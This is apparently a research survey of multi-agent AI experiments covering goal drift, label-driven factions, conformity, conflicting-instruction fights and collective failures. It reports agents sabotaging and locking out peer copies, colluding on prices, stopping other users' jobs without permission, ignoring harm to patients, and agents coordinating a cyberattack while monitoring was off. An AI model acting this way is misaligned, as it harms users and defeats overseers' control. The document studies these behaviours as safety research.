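Agents can also lose a rule by accident. When an agent's record of its work gets too long, software replaces the older part with a summary. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave seven models rules such as never to email anyone outside the company. The models never broke a rule while they could see it, but broke it in 30% of cases after a summary replaced the older text. There were no violations when the summary kept the rule, or when the rule was added back after each summary. The collective in the earlier example could have eleven perfect copies of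 its founding law and still break it if the law was missing from the notes its members used.

Chen found that violations of local rules rose by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 for safety norms the models had learned in training. Summaries do not reliably remove unwanted changes either. According to *ContextEcho* (2026), some models' manner and sense of identity drifted during long coding sessions, and 169 summaries across 57 sessions made almost no difference to this drift on average.

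The experiments most relevant to the worry about learning minds let agents improve themselves. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested a coding agent that saved lessons from its past work. At first it refused 99.4% of harmful requests, but after three rounds of ordinary programming tasks it refused only 54.4%. The underlying model had not changed, so deleting the lessons would have restored its original behaviour but also erased everything it had learned. Models that trained themselves on their own data also kept becoming less safe as training continued.

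*Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) found a similar trade-off in agents that rewrite their own instructions and memory. The methods that adapted best to new tasks were worse at preserving what the agents already knew. The study measured skills, and values might behave differently, but it suggests that a collective can't count on both fast learning and stability.

AI agents also fail in other ways on very long runs. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes a test in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business, sometimes for more than 20 million tokens. The better models usually make a profit, but every model has some runs in which it goes into a "meltdown" and rarely recovers. These meltdowns don't seem to depend on whether the model has run out of room for its record.

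Drift is also hard to define. A military agent that changes its priorities after receiving new intelligence may be doing what its commander would want. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) concludes that testers have no agreed way to tell this kind of adaptation from a real change of goal. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman face the same difficulty when they ask how a stored mind should apply old values to new circumstances.

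None of these tests lasted anywhere near a thousand years. For a ruling mind to have a 90% chance of keeping its goals that long, its risk of a lasting change would have to be below about 1 in 114,000 each month. To be 95% confident that the risk was that low, testers would need to see about 340,000 months of work without such a change. A collective could do this in one month by running 340,000 copies at once, but it would learn only how the mind behaves in its first month. That would be enough if the collective reset the mind every month, but by the year 900 the mind would still face questions that nobody had thought to include in the test.

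## Do groups of AI agents form factions?

AI agents that follow their goals perfectly can still divide into camps. In 2025 and 2026, researchers looked for camps among agents that voted, talked or competed for resources. In some experiments, a single word in the agents' instructions divided the group. In others, the agents drifted towards agreement, even when they started far apart.

### Factions that follow a label

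In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) ran groups of 9 to 25 agents built on up to five model families, such as Gemma and Qwen. The members of a group succeeded or failed together. In one game, they had 20 rounds to elect a leader with at least three-quarters of the votes. In another, they had to remove agents one at a time, each by a two-thirds vote, until only a few were left. Each round, every agent voted and sent a message to two others of its choice.

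The researchers varied whether agents saw labels giving every agent's model family, including their own. Some groups saw no labels, some saw true ones, and some saw false ones, so that a Qwen model might read that it was a Gemma. The models could not reliably detect the false labels. When asked which family they belonged to, they repeated the false label in 78% of their answers.

To find factions, Del Giudice and colleagues measured how often agents followed one another. If agent A messages agent B in five rounds and B's next vote matches A's in three of them, the link from A to B has a strength of 0.6. The researchers checked whether links were stronger between agents with the same label. They also used an algorithm to cluster agents that often agreed, without using the labels, and scored how well the clusters matched the labels. The score is about 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they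 match exactly. They counted a setting as factional only if both measures were clearly above chance over 50 runs.

Factions appeared in all 24 settings with true or false labels and in none of the 12 without labels. Scores were at most 0.08 without labels, but with true labels they ranged from 0.24 to 0.53 in the election and from 0.55 to 0.76 in the removal game. The factions followed the labels even when they were false. In one election, a Qwen model with a GPT label wrote that "supporting a Qwen representative weakens our collective influence". Agents also divided by colours such as teal and coral, so the reputations of the model families can't be the whole explanation.

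The researchers also had groups answer difficult science questions by electing a leader, whose answer became the group's. Labels lowered the success rate there too:

| Task | Agents | No labels | False labels | True labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elect a leader | 9 | 100% | 97% | 96% |
| Elect a leader | 12 | 99% | 96% | 86% |
| Elect a leader | 25 | 99% | 85% | 84% |
| Remove agents | 9 | 100% | 95% | 89% |
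| Remove agents | 12 | 83% | 58% | 50% |
| Science questions | 9 | 82% | 72% | 75% |
| Science questions | 12 | 72% | 62% | 64% |

True labels cut average success across the first five rows from 96% to 81%. More than 40% of that drop comes from the removal game with 12 agents. The average leaves out the removal game with 25 agents, which was too hard for almost every group. Only 8 of 100 runs of that game succeeded without labels, and none did with them.

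One run on a science question shows how a label can do harm. A Qwen agent had the right answer but voted for another Qwen agent that had the wrong one, reasoning that "Qwen models are usually reliable". A round later, it switched to the wrong answer. The agent it voted for won with seven of the nine votes, and the group got the question wrong.

The agents gained nothing by favouring their own label, but the election instructions were not entirely neutral. They described the leader as the group's only channel to humans, which may have encouraged the agents to ask whose interests the leader would represent. The models were also much smaller than the leading ones. A faction could block a decision but had no way to leave the group, so the experiment could not test whether factions would secede.

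Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding labels from agents that don't need them. This would be easy in a team that works together for an hour, but members of a lasting political unit would need names, jobs and records of who owns what, and any of these could serve as a label.

### Tribes written into the program

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) reports an experiment in which factions seem to form over a scarce resource. Seven agents repeatedly chose whether to try to use something like a set of charging points, without knowing how many points there were. Each agent contained a small language model with 124 to 410 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The model predicted how many agents would try next from how many had tried in recent rounds.

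A separate number, p, was the probability that an agent followed its model's prediction rather than doing the opposite. If the prediction implied a chance q that there would be room, the agent tried with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). For example, if q was 0.8, an agent with p = 1 would try 80% of the time and an agent with p = 0 would try 20% of the time. The seven agents started with values of p spread evenly from 0 to 1 and adjusted them as they won or lost.

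When there was room for only two, the agents sorted into two opposed groups of three and one loner within about 50 rounds, and this pattern stayed fairly stable for the rest of the 500 rounds. But Johnson had built the grouping mechanism into the program, which put agents into tribes, kept a loyalty score for each and moved disloyal agents to the tribe whose members had the most similar p. The language models only predicted numbers. Johnson says it is an open question whether such agents would form groups without this mechanism.

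The experiment is more informative about what factions do once they exist. When there was room for two agents, adding tribes cut the share of overloads, rounds in which too many agents tried, by about 12 percentage points. If each group acts as one and independently of the others, the variance of demand is proportional to the sum of the squared group sizes. That sum is 19 (9 + 9 + 1) for groups of three, three and one, and 49 for a single herd of seven. Dividing the agents into tribes therefore made the worst surges smaller. But when there was room for most of the agents, tribes made overloads slightly more common.

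### How a large group can split over a fact

Agents can also divide without labels or a built-in tribe mechanism if they have seen different evidence. In *Flag Game* (Pavlova and Tanaka, 2026), each agent saw only a small piece of the same country's flag. Some pieces identified the country, but others, such as a patch of plain red, could belong to dozens of flags. The agents then met in random pairs, and one agent in each pair told the other its guess.

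GPT-4o agents guessing which country a flag belonged to were most accurate in groups of 16, and accuracy fell in larger groups. Small groups were more likely to agree on the wrong country, and large groups were more likely to polarise. Pavlova and Tanaka called a group polarised if no country had 85% of the final guesses but at least two had 25% each. In one example, the flag was France's. Four agents didn't have enough evidence between them, 16 agreed on France, and 64 split between France and Peru, whose flag also has vertical red and white stripes.

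In Pavlova and Tanaka's explanation, agents with convincing pieces mostly keep their first guess and the others copy what they hear. A larger group is more likely to include an agent with a piece that settles the question. It is also more likely to include one whose piece points convincingly to the wrong country. If a share a of all pieces is of a certain kind, the chance that at least one of n agents gets such a piece is 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ. Suppose 20% of pieces reveal the right country and 5% point to a particular wrong one:

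| Agents | Chance that someone has convincing evidence for the right country | Chance that someone has convincing evidence for the wrong one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 59% | 19% |
| 16 | 97% | 56% |
| 64 | Almost 100% | 96% |

Once a group contains stubborn agents on both sides, neither side can convert the other, and their messages keep winning some of the other agents over to each guess. If those other agents copy both guesses equally readily, they will settle into a split of about four to one in this example. This explains why large groups split, but not why their average accuracy falls. To reproduce the fall, Pavlova and Tanaka had to assume that unsure agents accept one answer more readily than the other.

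Pavlova gives a different reason in an interview with Engelland (2026), *What a flag game teaches us about building better agent teams*. Pavlova says that in a small group you talk to everyone, but in a large one you mostly talk to people who already sound like you. This may well be true of many groups, but it can't explain these results, because the program chose the pairs at random.

Who hears whom did matter in other versions of the game. In groups of eight, GPT-4o agents did better than GPT-5.4 agents when they talked in pairs, but worse when all guesses were public. In a third version, the agents reported to a manager that saw none of the flag. A GPT-5.4 manager was right 57% of the time and a GPT-4o manager about 48%. When all guesses were public, telling agents more about how to use their peers' reports also raised accuracy, from 54% to 81%.

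Large groups were harder to correct. When the researchers gave an eighth of the agents a piece that clearly identified the flag, accuracy rose by 40 percentage points in a group of eight, but by only about 17 in a group of 128. Copies of one upload that did different jobs would also have different evidence, so they could split in this way even if they agreed on every goal. Pavlova and Tanaka think such a split can be less dangerous than agreement on something false, because some members of a split group still believe the truth.

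### How a large group can agree

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) reports that larger groups agreed more predictably when all members were copies of one model. In each round of a game, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of two words. Both gained 100 points if the words matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents remembered only their last five encounters, and nobody asked them to reach agreement as a group. To study very large groups, the researchers measured how likely a model was to choose each word given every possible set of memories, then ran simulations with those probabilities.

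Nearly every group ended up with all its members using the same word. Chance strongly influenced which word won in small groups but had almost no influence in large ones. For example, when copies of GPT-4o chose between "White" and "African", they settled on "African" in 60% of runs with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with 100 and practically all with 1,000.

The result could differ from what the agents preferred individually. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay". Large groups of Llama agents sometimes failed to agree, as with "old" and "young". Flint and colleagues explain that unanimity is unstable for some pairs of words, so a few dissenting choices are enough to move the group away from it.

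De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, measured this pull towards the majority in nine models. In groups of 50, they repeatedly chose an agent at random, told it everyone else's opinion and asked for its own. The chance that it picked the first of two opinions closely followed

P = ½(1 + tanh[β(m + h)])

Here m is the share of agents who hold the first opinion minus the share who hold the second, h is the model's own preference, and β is the strength of conformity. Suppose the model has no preference, β is 2, and the group is split 60 to 40, so m is 0.2. The next agent then joins the majority with probability 0.69. Since this is more than 0.6, the majority tends to grow, and it levels off at about 98%. If β is 0.5, the probability is only 0.55, and the group drifts back towards an even split, but without lasting camps,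 because the agents would keep changing sides.

Conformity can also keep a group united around an opinion that its members would not choose on their own. In one test, De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents with a fixed opinion to a group of 50. The group adopted that opinion and kept it after the researchers removed the 35 agents. On a question where the model's own preference was stronger, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect.

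### Do agents polarise by default?

Word choices and flags are not much like politics. *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (Yang, 2026) studied opinions on a scale from 0 to 100 in five leading models of mid-2026. Yang changed the opinion that an agent heard from a neighbour and measured how far the agent's own opinion moved. When the neighbour's opinion changed by 10 points, a DeepSeek agent moved 4.3 points and a Claude agent moved 1.5.

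No model moved away from a neighbour that strongly disagreed with it, so none showed the repulsion that could drive camps further apart. Yang then set up two communities with opposed opinions. The gap between them shrank to about half its original size or less by the end of the discussion, but only when agents had no special instructions. When Yang told them to favour evidence for what they already believed, the gap stayed the same or grew slightly.

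Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* that agents that exchange written messages typically reach a consensus. But a group may fail to converge even if its members don't move further apart. When Yang had groups of six argue in ordinary prose, the Claude and GPT agents ended up within a few points of each other, while the DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen agents remained 59 to 76 points apart. DeepSeek agents had been the easiest to influence one at a time, so a test on pairs of agents may be a poor guide to how a larger group will behave.

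Some agreement in these experiments came from what the models already knew rather than from discussion. Groups of Claude or GPT agents rejected the claim that the Earth is flat, whatever their initial opinions. Copies of one model may therefore look united on questions that their training has settled, but this is weak evidence of how they would handle unsettled ones.

The main evidence for polarisation comes from older models. In *Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents*, Piao, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave thousands of ChatGPT agents opinions on American politics and let them choose whom to talk to. After many conversations, the share of neutral agents fell from 40% to 22.5% on which party to support, 5.1% on banning abortion and 0.4% on gun control. The agents increasingly talked to others on their own side, and hearing from opponents sometimes made their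 views more extreme.

This conflicts with Yang's finding that agents don't move away from opponents. Differences in the models or the set-up may explain the conflict. Piao's agents had to write reasons for their current opinion and try to persuade others of it, which gave them a side to defend. They were also discussing subjects that people often argue about angrily online, so they may have been imitating the way people argue about politics. Running both experiments on the same models would help test these explanations, but nobody has done so yet.

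### Can the findings be reconciled?

Most of the results are consistent with agents tending to adopt what they see around them. This tendency produces agreement when all the agents hear the same mix of opinions and nothing stops them from changing their views. It can also maintain separate camps if agents use a label to decide whom to copy, or if some agents have evidence or instructions that keep their views fixed.

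The best test of this idea is in Yujiao Chen's *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026). Eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names shared out points for ten rounds. Each agent then made separate decisions about how to divide ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. When the agent could keep nothing for itself, the group's name alone made 12 of the 15 OpenAI models give their own side over 3 points more than the other. The typical gap in these models was about 6 points, and it fell to about 2 when the agent could keep points.

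What the agents had seen others do then mattered more. In 11 of the 15 OpenAI models, seeing a record of the earlier rounds increased favouritism by about 3.5 to 8 points. Chen also gave agents false records. When these showed the groups treating each other equally, favouritism almost disappeared. When they showed an agent's own group favouring the other side, the agent did so too.

Chen's results suggest that the label effect found by Del Giudice and colleagues might be smaller if agents had something to lose by favouring their own side. They also suggest that a weak bias could grow if a label made a few agents slightly partial and others saw this and copied it, so that after some rounds the group had a real history of favouritism. Humans also favour groups they joined for trivial reasons, but these agents may be following a pattern in their records without feeling any loyalty.

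The newest models that Chen tested seem less likely to start this process. GPT-6 Astra divided the points equally in 590 of 592 decisions after ordinary rounds, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 showed almost no favouritism. But Astra responded strongly to a false record in which each group had favoured itself. A collective of such agents might therefore be slow to form factions on its own, but still divide if an outsider or a few biased members set the example.

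Del Giudice and colleagues describe a case from outside the laboratory. In July 2026, about 1,200 separately launched agents ended up sharing a message board, and many of them organised themselves.

### What can short experiments show about lasting polities?

These experiments can identify causes that historical cases can't. Del Giudice and colleagues could run the same group fifty times with labels and fifty times without, whereas nobody can rerun Soviet history without the republics. If a label divides a group within 20 rounds, the founders of a long-lived collective have good reason to worry about labels.

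A short experiment that finds no split is much less informative. Suppose a group has a 1 in 10,000 chance of splitting in each round. Fifty games of 20 rounds would have about a 10% chance of producing a split. But a group that ran for 50,000 rounds would have a 99% chance of splitting, and at one round a minute this would take five weeks. Flint and colleagues ended each run once the agents agreed, so they did not observe how long the agreement would last. Their mathematical analysis suggests that it would usually be stable, but only for agents that remember nothing beyond their last five encounters.

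Some experiments run for longer. *Emergence World* is a simulated town where agents can talk, work, vote on laws and commit crimes. Its developers ran five towns for 15 days from the same starting point, according to *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026). Four towns were each populated by a single model, and the fifth had a mix of models. The outcomes ranged from stable government by discussion to the death of every agent. All ten agents in the Grok town died within four days, while all ten in the Gemini town survived despite extreme violence. Each town was run only once, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference was due to the model and how much to luck.

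*Emergence World* (2026) also has a category for towns where everyone survives and there is little crime, but nobody votes on proposals and the agents get nothing done together. Such a town has not split, but it is barely a political unit because it makes no decisions that could bind anyone. Counting survivors would miss this, so longer experiments should also check whether agents still obey decisions they voted against.

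Chen came closest to testing whether agents would leave. The agents could move to a richer group for free but did not do so on their own initiative. Many agents based on weaker models did move when the richer group invited them. The test only let individual members switch groups. A test of secession would have to let a whole faction take its share of the computers and set up its own government.

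## What do AI agents do when their assigned goals conflict?

Agents that favour their own colour or model family have nothing real to fight over. Anthropic created a real conflict by giving copies of the same model instructions that could not all be carried out. The copies soon began to sabotage one another, though copies of one recent model, Mythos 5, nearly always made peace eventually.

### Three copies and one program

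In each episode, three copies of a Claude model had to rewrite the same program, one in Rust, one in Go and one in TypeScript. At first, no copy knew that the others existed. The researchers ran 120 episodes with each model and watched each episode for four hours.

Each agent saw the others' work as damage to its own. Copies of every model quickly concluded that somebody was deliberately obstructing them. They locked one another out of accounts, shut down one another's programs and disguised their own code.

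Anthropic counts an episode as settled by force if one of the three agents shuts the others out, by passivity if all but one give up, and by truce if all three agree on a way to end the conflict. Most episodes with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended in force or had no settlement after four hours. These two models settled about 60% of their episodes by force, according to a Business Insider article quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Discovers AI Agents Given Conflicting Instructions Soon Tried to Sabotage Each*. Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 mostly reached a settlement within two hours, and 98% of episodes with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

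That figure makes Mythos 5 sound gentler than it was, because Anthropic also counts as truces some episodes in which one copy first locked the others out, then let them back in and negotiated. Anthropic concludes that models better at carrying out tasks are not necessarily better at coordinating, and may use force sooner.

*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) describes the experiment as closer to a stress test than to normal use, because the researchers chose the conflicting tasks and gave every agent full control of the shared machine. The results therefore don't show how often such fights happen elsewhere.

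The three copies never had a common authority to break away from, so their conflict was more like a power struggle than a secession. But the experiment shows that a shared origin is not enough to keep minds at peace. The copies had the same training and no grudges, yet a one-word difference in their instructions led them to fight.

### What produced the truces

Agents stopped fighting when they realized that the others had different orders and were not hostile. They then wrote apologies and explanations in the project's files, removed their harmful code and asked a human to decide. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had "behaved badly".

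Anthropic suspects that a truce depends partly on whether a model considers the other models' goals and likely reactions. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to do this and kept escalating. A truce may also depend on whether a model will stop and ask a person when its instructions no longer make sense.

In Fearon's terms, these fights came largely from missing information, which copies could easily share. A commitment problem may have remained, because any agent that kept control of the machine could have broken a truce later. Four hours is too short to show whether the truces would have lasted.

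In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents settled the matter by agreeing to compare the program's performance in each language and keep the winner. In one case, the Rust agent proposed this contest because it expected Rust to win, and reminded itself not to appear to pick measures that favored Rust. The Go and TypeScript agents lost and gave up the program.

The agents came closest to forming a political unit here, because they agreed on a rule for making a decision and the losers obeyed it. But two of the three users did not get what they asked for, and none had agreed to the contest. In a lasting collective, the losing users could restart their agents with orders never to concede. Peace between agents that work for different users may therefore last only as long as those users accept it.

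### Copies that choose alike

Copies can behave almost identically without cooperating. When Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time to build a game, 18 of them gave their separate versions of the code the same name. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Another group was asked to make something impressive, and more than half of the agents built one of two kinds of program. These agents could talk to one another, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

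In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where the agents could also communicate, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which left them all worse off. Hofstadter's idea of superrationality is that players who reason alike have a reason to cooperate, but these agents' similar reasoning led them all to defect.

The same thing happened when agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. Each set up a program that sent requests about 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

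Copies sometimes cooperated at other people's expense. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list. So the similarity between copies makes it easier to predict that they will act alike than whether they will cooperate.

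Randomness can help when members of a group need to do different things. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes a test with 24 groups of nine agents. A group needed at least six requests to resource A and at least two to resource B to finish all eight of its jobs. When every member of a group saw the same random number, 160 of the 216 agents chose A. When each member saw a different number, 158 chose A, but the choices were mixed within the groups, and nine of the 24 groups finished every job.

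Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than this, because they will have different histories and will not all be Claude models. The danger is greatest when many copies face the same new situation at once.

Copies that all defect together do not form factions, so the result would resemble the run on state property in the last years of the Soviet Union more than a secession. William Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation warns of such "sudden turns" in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026). His main example is a group of OpenAI agents that secretly coordinated a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Some of the agents reasoned that they should continue because their peers were continuing. OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for the test, and Anderson notes that many details are still unclear.

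He recommends using a different model to monitor agents, ideally one from a different model family. If a collective used copies of its workers as guards, whatever turned the workers against it might turn the guards against it too.

### Why a vote among copies can mislead

Shared mistakes also limit how far a collective can rely on majority votes to correct drift. Suppose again that each judge is wrong in 10% of cases. In a share c of cases, all the copies think alike and give the same answer, and in the rest they err independently. The majority is then wrong with probability

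0.1c + (1 − c)e

where e is the error rate of a majority of independent judges. More judges make e smaller but do nothing to the first term.

| Judges | Never think alike (c = 0) | Think alike in 20% of cases | Think alike in 50% of cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 4.2% | 6.4% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 2.1% | 5.0% |
| 99 | Almost 0% | 2.0% | 5.0% |

If copies think alike in half of all cases (c = 0.5), 99 of them are hardly better than nine. Their unanimity is also much less reassuring than that of independent judges. When nine such copies all agree, the chance that they are wrong is about 7%, which is not much better than asking one of them. For nine independent judges, it is about one in 390 million.

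Giving the copies different information does not necessarily solve the problem. Anthropic had groups of four agents discuss a choice, such as whom to hire, and then vote. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but individual members also knew facts that favoured the right one. Groups of most models chose correctly in only 17–36% of 400 episodes. Groups of Mythos 5 did so in about 85%, and a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. The members either didn't mention what only they knew or didn't press it once the others seemed to agree.

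A collective could therefore be united behind a decision that most of its members would reject if they pooled what they knew. It could make its votes more informative by including judges built on different models or raised as different people. But these judges would also be more likely to want different things, which could make the collective less united.

### When everyone keeps to their own part

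Newer models have partly learned to avoid conflict by working separately. Anthropic asked teams of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based game. In the largest teams, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code but completed few of them, because the changes often clashed. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents completed most of theirs, but each agent typically wrote almost everything in its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and got most of their changes accepted. Appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

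Dividing labour this way prevents conflict, but it might also make a collective easier to split. If each part of a system has a single owner, that owner could take the part with it if it left. Anthropic did not test this, because its agents had no reason to leave.

The more immediate problem is that no agent looks after the team's work as a whole. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine copies of it, one acting as manager and eight as programmers. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between saving lives and saving money.

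The teams generally chose worse than the single agents. With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A model's behaviour alone or in one kind of team is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour in another kind of team.

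Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Team members were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real patient data. When they saw it missing sick patients, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to someone else. Averaged over the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. The difference was about 4 points among runs that matched on whether agents tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it. The evidence for this explanation was weaker in the news task.

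Two measures helped most when combined. The manager made one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, with power to change any file, and wrote a safety document before dividing up the work. That programmer got the team to test and repair the program, while the document seemed to make the team more cautious. A group chat and reviews of one another's work did not reliably help. On the sepsis task, telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety wasn't enough.

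This finding is about teamwork, not fragmentation, since all the agents wanted the same result and none resisted the manager. Srinivasan and colleagues also tested only Claude models. But their result qualifies Bednar's case for several imperfect checks on power, because eight reviewers who each check one part may all miss a danger that appears only when the parts are combined.

### One agent for each person or one for everyone

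Members of a real collective would often have separate interests and draw on the same resources. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied this in 77 simulated scenarios. In some, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In others, programmers competed to get fixes into a shared program before a deadline, patients needed urgent appointments at a full clinic, or groups of people arranged a joint meal or trip. Either one agent acted for everybody, or each person had their own agent and the agents could message one another.

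| Task and measure | Opus 5: one agent for all | Opus 5: one each | Sonnet 5: one agent for all | Sonnet 5: one each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing budget (share of best possible value) | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Program repairs (share of best possible value) | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic (urgent patients seen in time, with displaced patients rebooked) | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

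In the group orders and bookings, a single agent was about twice as likely to honour a particular person's request, such as ordering them only a side dish.

The separate agents failed for different reasons in different settings. In the computing task, many agents never acted, especially in larger teams. With Sonnet 5, the share that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In the group orders, the agent that placed the order had usually been sent the request but often hadn't read it before ordering.

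The remedies differed too. In the computing task, Paliskara and colleagues added a leader with no jobs of its own and told it to get the most valuable work done. Teams of four and eight did better with this leader than a single agent acting for everybody, even when the leader could only give advice. In the group orders, letting only a leader place the order barely helped. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages helped much more. At the clinic, clearer booking instructions raised Opus 5's success from 71% to 95% without a leader.

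These results are more relevant to fragmentation than the sepsis experiment is, because the agents served people with different interests. They show what members can lose by acting separately, and so what a common authority might be worth to them. But no agent could take its share of the budget and leave, so the experiment can't show when members would leave despite that benefit.

GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this kind of interference usually produced more total value than other runs of the same scenario. Still, someone whose jobs kept being stopped or shrunk might prefer a separate budget, even if the group as a whole was better off.

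### How selfishness spreads in large groups

A collective that starts out cooperative may not stay that way if its selfish members do better and others copy them. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated this with three small models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They asked each model to write strategies for three games, then turn those strategies into code. Some strategies were meant to benefit the group and others the player.

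In the simplest game, each player either keeps one unit or contributes it to a common fund, which is doubled and shared equally among all players. In a group of four, a contributor gets back half of its unit, so it loses 0.5. In a group of 64, it gets back only about 0.03 and loses about 0.97. The group earns the most when everyone contributes, but a player in the larger group gains almost twice as much by keeping its unit.

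The simulation ran for 2,000 generations with 512 users, each with one agent. After every set of games, each user compared results with another user chosen at random and was more likely to copy that user's setup if it had earned more. The table shows averages from near the end, with total earnings on a scale from 0% (the worst possible result) to 100% (the best).

| Game | Cooperative agents, groups of 4 | Earnings, groups of 4 | Cooperative agents, groups of 64 | Earnings, groups of 64 |
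| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common fund | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Using a renewable resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Small groups protect cooperation partly by chance. If half of all agents are cooperative, about one in 16 random groups of four will contain only cooperative agents. Such groups earn a lot, and other users copy them. A random group of 64 has practically no chance of being entirely cooperative, so selfish agents nearly always have someone to exploit.

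The agents in these games were anonymous and could not talk, punish one another or choose their partners. De Figueiredo and Weingast likewise found that cooperation without a central authority can fail once a group gets too large. Willis and colleagues suggest that large populations of agents will need reputations, ways to communicate or limits on what agents can do, but did not test these.

The agents were also regrouped at random after each game, so no group lasted long enough to split. If the cooperative agents could have recognised one another, they would have had a strong reason to leave the groups of 64 and form small groups of their own.

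## Do distance and differences in speed pull a collective apart?

The agents in these experiments could message one another almost instantly. Members of a collective that spread across a planet, or between stars, would have to wait for replies. The rulers of old empires also had to wait, and the delays gave their distant officials a lot of independence.

### Slow messages in human empires

The Roman Empire at its peak covered 33 degrees of latitude and surrounded a sea of 2.5 million square kilometres. In *The shape of the Roman world*, Scheidel thinks holding on to the empire must have been a formidable challenge. In AD 193 the governor of Egypt announced the accession of the emperor Pertinax more than two months after it happened. About three weeks after the announcement, Pertinax's own guards killed him. Armies on the Danube and in Syria then proclaimed rival emperors, but each rival wanted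 to rule the whole empire rather than break away from it.

ORBIS, a computer model of Roman transport, estimates how long journeys across the empire took and how much they cost. History Today's *Getting the Measure of Ancient Rome* reports that, in the model, marching an army was nearly always cheaper than moving goods and slaves between regions. This suggests the empire was much harder to hold together than to expand.

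Later empires had the same problem over longer distances. *The Impact of the Telegraph on Anglo-Japanese Diplomacy during the Nineteenth Century* (Nicholls, 2009) describes how the first British ministers in Japan had to rely on their own judgement because a letter to Britain and back took over four months. Spanish governors in the Americas could suspend a royal order that did not suit local conditions, using the formula "I obey but do not comply".

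The best statistics on this question come from *Inadvertent Expansion*, a study of the great powers since 1816. It classifies 251 cases in which one of them took foreign territory. In 55 of these (22%), people on the spot acted without permission from the capital. These unauthorized conquests were significantly more common where the territory had no telegraph connection. But fast communication did not guarantee obedience. Japanese officers began the conquest of Manchuria in 1931 although Tokyo could reach them by telegraph, and their government eventually accepted the result.

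These officers disobeyed in order to enlarge their empires, so the figures are evidence about control, not breakup. The link between slow messages and breakup is much less clear. Britain lost thirteen American colonies when a letter took weeks to cross the Atlantic, but kept Nova Scotia, which was just as hard to reach. It lost India in 1947, long after the telegraph and telephone had made India easy to reach.

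### Fast minds on one planet

A signal in optical fibre takes about 0.1 seconds to reach the far side of the Earth. People barely notice this delay in a phone call, but an upload running a million times faster than a human would experience it as a wait of about 28 hours. The table shows one-way signal times and how long they would feel to faster minds.

| Destination | Human speed | 1,000 times faster | 1,000,000 times faster |
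| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Far side of the Earth | 0.1 seconds | 1.7 minutes | 28 hours |
| Mars | 3–22 minutes | 2–15 days | 6–42 years |
| Nearest star | 4.2 years | 4,200 years | 4.2 million years |
| Across the Milky Way | 100,000 years | 100 million years | 100 billion years |

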